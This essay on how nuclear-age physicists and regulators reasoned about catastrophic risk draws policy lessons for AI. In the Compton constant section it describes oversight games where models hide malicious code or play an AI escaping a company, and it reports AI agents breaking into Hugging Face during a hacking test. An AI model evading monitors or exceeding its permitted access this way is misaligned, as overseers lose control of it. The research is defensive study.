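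This works when small tests resemble the large case, and Chicago Pile-1 shows how they might not. If somebody had stacked the bricks without understanding the physics, every pile with k below 1 would have settled at a steady neutron level, and a long series of successful tests would have suggested that piles always settle. A careful experimenter might have noticed that each new layer raised the level by more than the last. Plotting the inverse of the level would have given a line heading towards zero, and a good estimate of the size at which the pile would stop settling, but choosing that plot takes some theory.

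Testing also works only if the failures are small enough to survive. Boiler explosions killed many people, but others learned from them and built better boilers. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests using smaller accidents to check estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that can't be repeated. If an estimate also predicts how often lesser accidents should happen, people can count those accidents and compare the total with the prediction.

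AI has now had some lesser accidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. A limited failure therefore changed a company's plans, which defenders of testing can reasonably call a success. But the test itself harmed an outside company that had no part in it. This makes testing a weaker substitute for theory with the most capable models than with drugs or boilers.

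### Ord's objection to Trinity

Ord gives the physicists credit for checking, which he thinks some scientific teams would not have done. He objects to the conditions under which they did it. His argument has four steps:

1. Igniting the air would have killed everyone.
2. The physicists relied on an argument that this could not happen, and even excellent arguments sometimes contain mistakes.
3. Secrecy ruled out any external review, and the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe, because it would greatly benefit their country.
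4. So they could not be sure enough, given the stakes, and a handful of scientists from one nation arguably had no right to decide for everyone else that they were.

Ord remarks that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than this calculation did. According to *#72*, a podcast interview with Ord about his book *The Precipice* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), nobody even told the president about the danger, as far as anyone knows. Ord would have liked a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch, both of which were possible in wartime.

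He also points to Germany, where the worry was that fission itself might not stop. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction was absolutely certain to stay under control. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a glowing star. Any country with a bomb project could have taken this risk for the whole world, whether or not its scientists had done the calculation.

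### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord's premise about mistaken arguments has some simple mathematics behind it. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. The probability of catastrophe is then

**P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)**

where P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. A safety report can supply only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. They suppose that such a careful report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

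P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The same applies to a claim that something is impossible, which only sets P(X|A) to zero. If the Trinity argument had a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, the most Ord would tolerate, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were still one in a thousand, the total risk would be one in 100,000. That is more than three times the limit of three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton.

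Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. The model may leave out something important. Or somebody may get the sums wrong, as with the Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so if each has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the argument has about a three in a thousand chance of failing.

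Error rates in other fields help show whether those rates are realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that top journals do. They also estimate that hospital staff make dose errors in 1–2% of cases. Physicists with time to check their work should do better, though perhaps not thousands of times better.

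Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, an influential analysis put the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The experts had in fact missed a flaw. They relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not already destroyed the Earth, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the mistake did no harm.

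One objection to this reasoning is that, because no argument is certain, it might rule out even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. In a discussion on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a reader raised the same difficulty about Trinity, pointing out that it was logically possible for *not* exploding the bomb to ignite the atmosphere. But only the bomb would produce the heat that fusion needs, so the two possibilities weren't equally likely.

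A more serious weakness is that the answer depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is close to a pure guess. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the Trinity figure would fall to one in 100 million.

There are good reasons to put the chance of ignition very low. The physicists had three arguments against it, from temperature, energy loss and the size of bomb needed, and ignition required all three to fail. If each independently had a 1% chance of a flaw, all three would be flawed only one time in a million. They were not fully independent, because the same small group produced them using much of the same physics, so the true chance that all three were flawed lies between one in a hundred and one in a million. The chance of ignition was lower still, because the air would also have had to be flammable.

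### Castle Bravo

Ord's best evidence is Castle Bravo, a test in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb produced 15 megatons, more than double the predicted yield, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives as 6 to 7 megatons and Ord gives as 5. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

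The fuel contained two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses readily, and they assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 too, producing tritium and another neutron. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The designers' arithmetic was correct, but their model left out the lithium-7 reaction.

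Ord sees this as the same laboratory making a serious mistake on a similar problem, with more time and better knowledge than in 1942. Mike, the hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1952, also exceeded its predicted yield. It produced 10.4 megatons, while Physics Today's *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations* (2015) gives the prediction as 7. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Precipice* quotes Ord's verdict that, of the thermonuclear calculations of the summer of 1942, "they got one right and one wrong".

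Two calculations are too few to establish an error rate, and these two had different purposes. The Castle Bravo designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, and a best estimate can easily be off by a factor of two or three. The ignition calculation was a worst case, and Trinity still fell short of the energy needed by a factor of more than a hundred million. An error as large as the one at Castle Bravo would have made no practical difference.

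Ord and colleagues answer in part that conservative assumptions are not enough. Exaggerating every number protects against errors in the numbers but not against a process nobody thought of. Castle Bravo was a failure of that kind, and LA-602, the 1946 ignition report, left open the chance of a more complicated kind of burning. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Castle Bravo when they concede that Fermi could have been wrong about his pile. Still, an overlooked process would have had to make up a gap of eight orders of magnitude, and the one in Castle Bravo made up less than one. Ord is right that the physicists should have had outside reviewers, but he is less convincing when he suggests that Trinity was a real gamble with human survival.

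### The sceptic's version

A sceptic about AI risk can take the same story and argue as follows:

1. In 1942 some of the world's best physicists worried that a new technology might end the world.
2. The danger was imaginary.
3. Today's fears about AI also come from experts who are speculating about something that has never happened.
4. So those fears are probably imaginary too.

Bethe's remark to Horgan that the whole idea was "such absolute nonsense" suits this argument, but he thought so because he had done the calculation. Sceptics need a similar reason to dismiss the danger from AI, so a theory of AI would be as useful to them as to Yudkowsky and Soares. Past false alarms are also poor evidence by themselves, because if an alarm about the end of the world had ever been correct, nobody would be around to count it. Tegmark and Bostrom made this point about the collider.

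The nuclear story also includes confident reassurances that turned out to be wrong. In 1939, as Wiblin and colleagues note, Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and three years later he ran one. Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors on the formula, found a better example in a 1940 issue of *Scientific American*. The article, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", reported that a chain reaction in uranium had died out in a French experiment because the neutrons moved too fast. It added that most scientists thought this was very likely true in general.

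The experiment was sound, but engineers could change the conditions by slowing the neutrons with graphite, or by using uranium-235 or plutonium, in which fast neutrons also cause fission. In *Don't Worry*, Sandberg proposes that a claim of impossibility is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions, or the result extends smoothly to new ones, or the danger requires the impossible thing. He applies this to the claim that AI will always make things up. Even if that's true, it doesn't make AI safe, since people also make things up and can still be dangerous.

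The ignition story supports a more modest sceptical conclusion, that expert alarm does not prove danger and that a frightening mechanism may turn out to be impossible once somebody works through the details.

### The dispute over Zhao's comment

In the summer of 2026, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, used the ignition story in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter about the speed of AI development signed by employees of AI companies. He wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. He feared that an arms race with China would lead to similar recklessness with AI.

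A critic replied in August that Zhao's history was mostly wrong. Teller did raise the possibility, but the scene in which Oppenheimer tells Groves that the chances are "near zero" comes from Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* and is at best a dramatisation. The critic also rejected the idea that the physicists went ahead without knowing whether everyone would die, saying that by the time of the test they had found the probability to be zero with reasonable certainty.

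The critic is right about the physics. The fear was that nitrogen would fuse, not that oxygen would burn. Measurements from 1976 suggest that nitrogen nuclei probably fuse at most half as readily as LA-602 assumed.

The critic's history is a little too simple, though. LA-602 came after Trinity, so it can't by itself show what anyone knew at the time of the test. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain by then that the atmosphere would not ignite, but Compton apparently never was.

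Zhao wanted an example of people knowingly taking a terrible risk because they were in a race. Atmospheric ignition is a poor example, because those who understood the calculation didn't believe they were taking that risk. Castle Bravo would have been a better one. During its arms race with the Soviet Union, the United States exploded a bomb whose power its designers had badly misjudged, and islanders and fishermen suffered as a result.

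## Risk limits and proof of safety before building

Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. He had no calculated probability to compare with it, but a limit like this can become a rule. Someone sets the highest acceptable risk, and anyone who wants to build a dangerous technology has to show that the actual risk is lower. Nuclear regulators work roughly this way, and Max Tegmark, among others, wants AI regulators to do the same.

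### Was three in a million acceptable?

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes Compton's limit as the only documented attempt to decide how much risk of ignition was acceptable. AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set the limit, because he lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and never disputed it.

One way to judge it is to work out the expected number of deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, which gives

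**2.3 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 6,900**

For each person, the risk was of the same order as that of dying in a single skydiving jump.

By the standards of the time, 6,900 deaths was not many. The Second World War killed about 70 million people in six years, or about 30,000 a day, so a bomb that ended it a few hours sooner would have saved enough lives to offset the risk. Compton also believed that the alternative might be a Nazi victory, and AI Impacts concludes that this may have made his limit reasonable. But Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, so by then the need to beat Hitler to the bomb no longer justified the risk.

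The figure of 6,900 also leaves out everyone not yet born. AI Impacts cites an analysis that estimates there will be between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴ future people, which raises the expected deaths to between 30 million and 3 × 10⁴⁸. That range is too wide to support many conclusions, but even its low end is nearly half the death toll of the war.

The physicist Adrian Kent proposed a far stricter limit in 2000, during the argument over whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was safe. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had put the risk below two in a hundred million and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent pointed out that a risk that high would still mean 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would let the collider run if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. Working from regulators' existing radiation limits, he suggested an annual risk of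 at most 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Compton's limit is three billion times looser than Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

Kent's numbers are too strict to use, because the chance of a mistake in any safety argument is far greater than 10⁻¹⁵. He is more convincing on procedure. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on the acceptable risk well in advance, whereas Compton, if Buck is right, set the limit for a project he was helping to run.

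Compton had a limit but no probability for the risk he faced, and hardly anyone has named a limit for AI. AI Impacts found many estimates of the danger, such as the 5–10% chance of an outcome like human extinction that the median researcher gave in one survey, but only one limit. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that his "might be as high as" 2% if people would learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. With today's population, 2% comes to 160 million expected deaths.

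### Tegmark's Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students, defines the Compton constant as the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI and suggests a way to estimate it. Tegmark, whose own figure was 90%, then called on AI companies to calculate it themselves before they release such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

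The research behind it concerns scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. People would check a modest AI, which would check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. Every step has to work, so the chance of keeping control is

**P(control) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

where each p is the chance that the overseer wins at that step. Ten steps that each work 95% of the time would succeed together only 60% of the time.

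To get realistic values, Engels and colleagues set language models against each other in four games. In one, a model hid a malicious function in a computer program and another model looked for it. In another, a model played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while a second model tried to stop it. The other two were a debate in front of a judge and the party game Mafia. The researchers gave the models chess-style ratings, worked out how quickly attackers and overseers improve as models become more capable, and calculated the best number of steps for supervising a much stronger system. They chose a gap of 400 rating points, at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about one point every eleven games.

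| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Escape from the company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is worse than it looks, since a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

The closest match to 90% in Engels and colleagues' results is the failure rate in the last two games; they give no overall figure of 90%. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from November 2025, Tegmark said that control had failed 92% of the time in "our most optimistic scenario", but in the published results control failed 48% of the time in the best game. He also said that his "over 90%" assumed that companies could legally release superintelligence without anyone's approval. With regulation, he was "actually quite optimistic".

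So the 90% is Tegmark's judgement about an unregulated future, with some support from simple games. The paper acknowledges that the researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and that in real life a failure at one step might make failures at other steps more likely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using this kind of oversight in production, so the estimate concerns a plan that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has carried out.

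One reader of Singham's *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*, a blog post that discusses Tegmark's proposal, asked what an AI calculation would measure, since the bomb physicists had at least known the relevant physics. This is a good question, and the four games don't resolve it. Another reader doubted that probabilities made sense here, because runaway fusion in the air is either physically possible or it isn't. But a probability can express uncertainty about a fact, as when a doctor gives the probability that a patient has a disease, although the patient either has it or doesn't.

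Tegmark's reply is mostly about who should have to produce evidence. Expert estimates of the risk run from negligible to more likely than not, so he and his students think any progress towards a better estimate is valuable. He has also invited anyone with a better plan for controlling superintelligence to publish it so that others can look for flaws. His policy doesn't depend on the 90% figure being right. If nobody can calculate the risk, nobody can show that it is low, and under his rule nobody may build. This argument is consistent, but it rests on the rule, and the 90% figure adds little to it.

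Engels and colleagues also point out that a single probability is not enough if people take the same risk again and again. If a company launches a new system at regular intervals τ, and each launch has a probability p of ending human control, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

**t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)**

With one launch a year, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after 6.6 years if p is 10%, and after about 230,000 years if p is Compton's three in a million. The formula assumes that each launch carries the same risk regardless of how earlier launches turned out, which may be wrong. Once Trinity had failed to ignite the atmosphere, a second bomb of the same kind was very unlikely to ignite it.

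### Safety goals for reactors

In the debate with Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, Tegmark cited nuclear reactors as the example to follow. He said the law requires a company to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. Engels and colleagues also call this an American requirement. Both overstate the rule. The document Engels and colleagues cite is a staff paper about the safety goals of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which are policy targets, not conditions written into the law.

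The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986 that say living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Because these goals are hard to check directly, NRC staff also use a target of less than a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. To get a licence, a company mostly has to satisfy much more detailed engineering rules.

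Engineers calculate the risk of core damage by listing the events that could start an accident and multiplying the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, the backup generators then fail one time in 100, and the operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The frequency of core damage from this cause is

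**1/20 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/20,000 per year**

Adding up all such sequences gives the total for the plant.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once. The first large American study of reactor risk came out that year and put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers later found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty.

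Five large power reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American target, although only Three Mile Island was under American rules. Still, reactor engineers can compare their record with a target, and they have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has anything like this for the loss of control over AI. An AI clever enough to get past one safeguard might also get past the others, much as a fire started by one candle at Browns Ferry disabled several systems.

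### Making the developer prove it

The idea from nuclear reactor regulation that has carried over best to AI is that the operator must prove safety. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose that a regulator should set limits for certain catastrophic risks and that developers should have to show they are below those limits before they go ahead. Developers would submit technical evidence from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and the way they trained it, along with evidence about the company, such as its information security, safety culture and emergency plans. The regulator could refuse permission because evidence was missing, even if it had not found a danger.

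*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades, and Britain requires its nuclear operators to produce them.

Safety cases can go badly wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that those who wrote its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for over thirty years. An AI company that writes the safety case for its own product will also be tempted to assume the product is safe, so a regulator would need people who could find the flaws in the case.

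Ball doubts that such a regulator would work for AI, partly because of its method. Aviation regulators ask for specific statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than proof that the plane will never crash, and a general-purpose AI model has no obvious equivalent. He also argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.

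Ball also worries that a regulator set up to prevent catastrophe would soon have to consider job losses too, and that established interests would use it to block useful technology. He said he would not be particularly worried about the outcome if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law. But he doesn't expect a real regulator to limit itself to that question.

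Tegmark answers that a law can name the harms society won't accept and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them, without defining superintelligence or saying how to make it safe. He would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a new system will not overthrow the American government. He says that waiting to learn from experience worked for cars but won't work for a technology where even one mistake would be unacceptable.

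Ball is right that much of the evidence about an AI model can only come from the model, whereas a reactor designer can test fuel and pumps separately, long before the reactor exists. This makes it hard to demand full proof before any training starts, but licensing could still proceed in stages, with permission to train each somewhat stronger model depending on evidence from the previous one. Nor does Ball's point excuse a company from making a safety case before it releases a finished system. The two men disagree most about the size of the danger. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, and anyone who agrees with him will find almost any licensing system too burdensome.

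### What AI companies had adopted by late 2026

Most leading developers now have frontier safety policies, their own rules for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and counts twelve such policies. They resemble a reactor operator's safety goals, except that AI developers choose the goals themselves.

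The law has started to add to AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI rules, although its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026). The new framework's risk assessments apply to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around human oversight. American reactor builders traditionally needed one permit to build and a second licence to operate. The AI rules are much closer to the operating licence, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

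After that break-in, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold while it did smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August. This is close to affirmative safety, but OpenAI decided for itself how much evidence was enough, and by its own account it restarted the run on 28 August. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed the company to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law could let someone outside the company decide how much evidence is enough.

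Complete safety cases are still rare. One kind relies on control techniques, which are meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Researchers have worked out what this kind should look like, but according to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody has yet demonstrated one.

### Reporting accidents

American reactor operators have to notify the NRC within hours of a serious event and usually send a written report within 60 days. The accident at Three Mile Island showed why such reporting matters. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They caught their mistake in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators had received no clear warning about Davis-Besse.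 They made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. Within a year the industry founded an institute to share such lessons.

California has adapted this for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

Companies also report some failures voluntarily. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. Another laboratory could learn from this, as the operators of Three Mile Island could have learned from the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. The episode is less encouraging for safety cases, because a case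 written before the failures would have relied on the tests that missed them.

### Who pays

In 1957 American companies wanted to build nuclear plants but could not buy enough insurance. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage. At first the government covered most of the $560 million. Today each site has to carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the bill up to a total of about $16 billion.

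International nuclear conventions make the operator alone liable, whether or not it was negligent, so victims don't have to work out whether to sue the plant or the company that made a faulty valve. American law achieves much the same result in a more complicated way. In return for this strict liability, most countries cap the amount an operator can owe.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes the same bargain for AI. Developers of frontier models would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and they would have to carry insurance for that liability. Trout expects the insurers to study the risks, monitor the developers and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. He presents this as a way to supplement regulation, not replace it.

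It could not be a replacement, because liability fails in the cases that worry Tegmark most. When Ball said that a company which released a harmful system would face lawsuits, Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone was dead. Ball conceded the point and added that even a $100 trillion pandemic would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most victims without compensation. A cap on liability makes this worse in one way, since developers have less reason to worry about damage above it. Trout's scheme is better suited to accidents the size of Three Mile Island, where insurers might do some good if they can learn to price a risk with so little history.

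### The demon core

Having governments build dangerous technology, which some people prefer to regulating companies, does not rule out accidents. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that nuclear technology was easier to control than AI because states developed it, but that accidents still happened. The best-known accidents involved a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos, later known as the demon core.

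On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was alone at night, stacking bricks of tungsten carbide around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium and brought it closer to a chain reaction. He dropped one onto the pile, the reaction surged, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules, including by saying that nobody should do such experiments alone.

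Nine months later, Louis Slotin was lowering a dome of beryllium, another neutron reflector, over the same ball with seven other people in the room. He held the dome open with a screwdriver instead of the spacers that would have kept it from closing. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin knocked the dome away, probably saving the others, and died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped assembling such experiments by hand only after this accident, and its physicists moved to a control room about a quarter of a mile away.

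These accidents are good evidence against the idea that state ownership brings safety. The government owned the laboratory, the plutonium and the secrets, and a physicist still relied on a screwdriver. But Los Alamos had no outside regulator, so the accidents don't support Homeland Security News Wire's further suggestion that regulation would not meaningfully address the dangers of AI either. The people who wanted the experiments done also decided whether they were safe enough, without having to justify that decision to anyone else. The United States kept promotion and regulation of civilian reactors in a single agency until 1975, when the NRC took over as a separate regulator.

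## The Manhattan Project as a model and as a warning

People who want to copy the Manhattan Project for AI mostly admire its speed. When Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, nobody had yet run a nuclear reactor. Less than three years later, the United States had built two kinds of atomic bomb and used both. Critics of the comparison point out that by those years Germany had already given up on building a bomb in time for the war, even though fear of Germany had led the physicists to start the work.

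### How the army ran it

Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, had one product to deliver, a bomb that an aircraft could carry, in time to affect the war. He had enough money that he rarely had to choose between approaches, so he paid for several ways of enriching uranium at once, and for both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb. Ord finds it remarkable that the two efforts, which had little in common technically, produced bombs that were dropped on Japan within three days of each other. He partly credits good forecasting, which let managers move money to whichever bomb was falling behind.

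Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of American GDP, or roughly $120 billion a year in today's economy, yet the whole programme cost no more than nine days of the war. Bad working conditions kept turnover high, so about half a million people worked on the project at some point. Only 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists. Groves told most of the others only what their task required, and many of the young women who adjusted the dials on Oak Ridge's separation machines did not know what the machines were for.

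Secrecy also protected the budget. The British experts who persuaded Washington that a bomb was practical had estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. A peacetime programme might not have survived an error of that size, but Groves's did, partly because most members of Congress didn't know they were funding it.

### Calls for a second one

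Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an AI version in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay he published online in June 2024. It goes roughly like this:

1. Companies will soon spend about a hundred times as much on training AI as they did in 2024, and better methods will multiply the effect.
2. That will be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.
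3. Armed forces will need AGI to compete.
4. So the American government will take over the leading research, lock down its secrets and race China.

He offered this mainly as a forecast of what would happen whether people liked it or not. The inference from the third step to the fourth is the weakest. The United States needs fighter aircraft but buys them from private companies, so military importance alone doesn't imply a government takeover.

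That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation to Congress, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes. The proposal was milder than its name suggests. The Commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Groves also had top priority for supplies, but the government owned his factories.

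Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", returned to the comparison in July 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. He tied it to a revival of nuclear power, which would supply the electricity for AI. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use AI to speed up research.

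The Genesis Mission has little in common with the Manhattan Project. It has no single product and no clear point at which it would be finished. A commentary in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong publication, adds that talent, technology and capital now move freely between countries, and that competition over AI extends from basic research to industry. It predicts a long contest rather than a sprint.

By the end of September 2026, none of these calls had produced a Manhattan Project for AI. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks that month, still described the heads of private companies as the people who decide when to release powerful models. These companies were also building on an industrial scale without military direction. CSIS cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has been building enormous data centres around Memphis with gigawatt-scale power supplies.

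Burnham and Fixler (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, would copy a different part of the Manhattan Project's history. They credit the bomb to America's appeal to foreign scientists and its openness with close allies, especially Britain. The record supports them. Fourteen physicists and chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes left Germany soon after Hitler came to power. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in England, worked out that a uranium bomb might need only a few kilograms of material. When the British sent their findings to Washington, the head of the American uranium committee filed them away without showing them to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. A country that copied only Groves's secrecy and budget would miss the foreign scientists and allied help that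 got the project started.

### Building AI first, or making it safe

Some people use the same name for a very different project. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, which would concentrate money and talent on understanding and controlling advanced AI. A government could run such a project without racing China to superintelligence, and the two efforts have different requirements.

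A project to build a system before rivals do depends on secrecy, because its advantage disappears once a rival has the same system. A safety project, by contrast, benefits when rivals copy its work. If Soviet spies had stolen better procedures for handling plutonium, fewer people would have died and the United States would have lost nothing.

Groves's methods suit a safety project less well, though. He knew he had succeeded when the bomb exploded, but no single test can show that an AI system will stay under control. AI safety also needs a good deal of insight, which a government can't get just by adding more of the money and labour that Groves relied on so heavily.

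The two goals also overlap in practice. One of the main methods for making chatbots follow instructions came partly from safety research, and it made them useful enough to sell. A government that funded only safety research might still speed up the race, so it would have to decide which results to share.

### Racing a rival that had stopped

Haydn Belfield, who has also proposed an AI agreement modelled on the NPT, is the best-known source of the warning that AI developers may misjudge their rivals as the atomic scientists did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) sets out the case:

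1. Most of the scientists who pushed for an American bomb did so because they feared a German one.
2. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of workers and raw materials.
3. So there was no German bomb for the American project to deter.
4. Its actual effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner and give the Soviet Union secrets to steal.

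Germany left the race for a bomb three months before Groves got his job, so the United States spent nearly all of the project's money after its rival had dropped out. Albert Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known Germany would fail.

Einstein probably blamed himself too much for his letter to Roosevelt. Posner (2026) writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the letter precipitated the Manhattan Project, but more than three years separate the two. By the spring of 1940, the committee that Roosevelt set up in response had allocated only $6,000, all of it for graphite (Cirincione, *History of the Nuclear World, Part I*). The British calculations did much more to start the large project.

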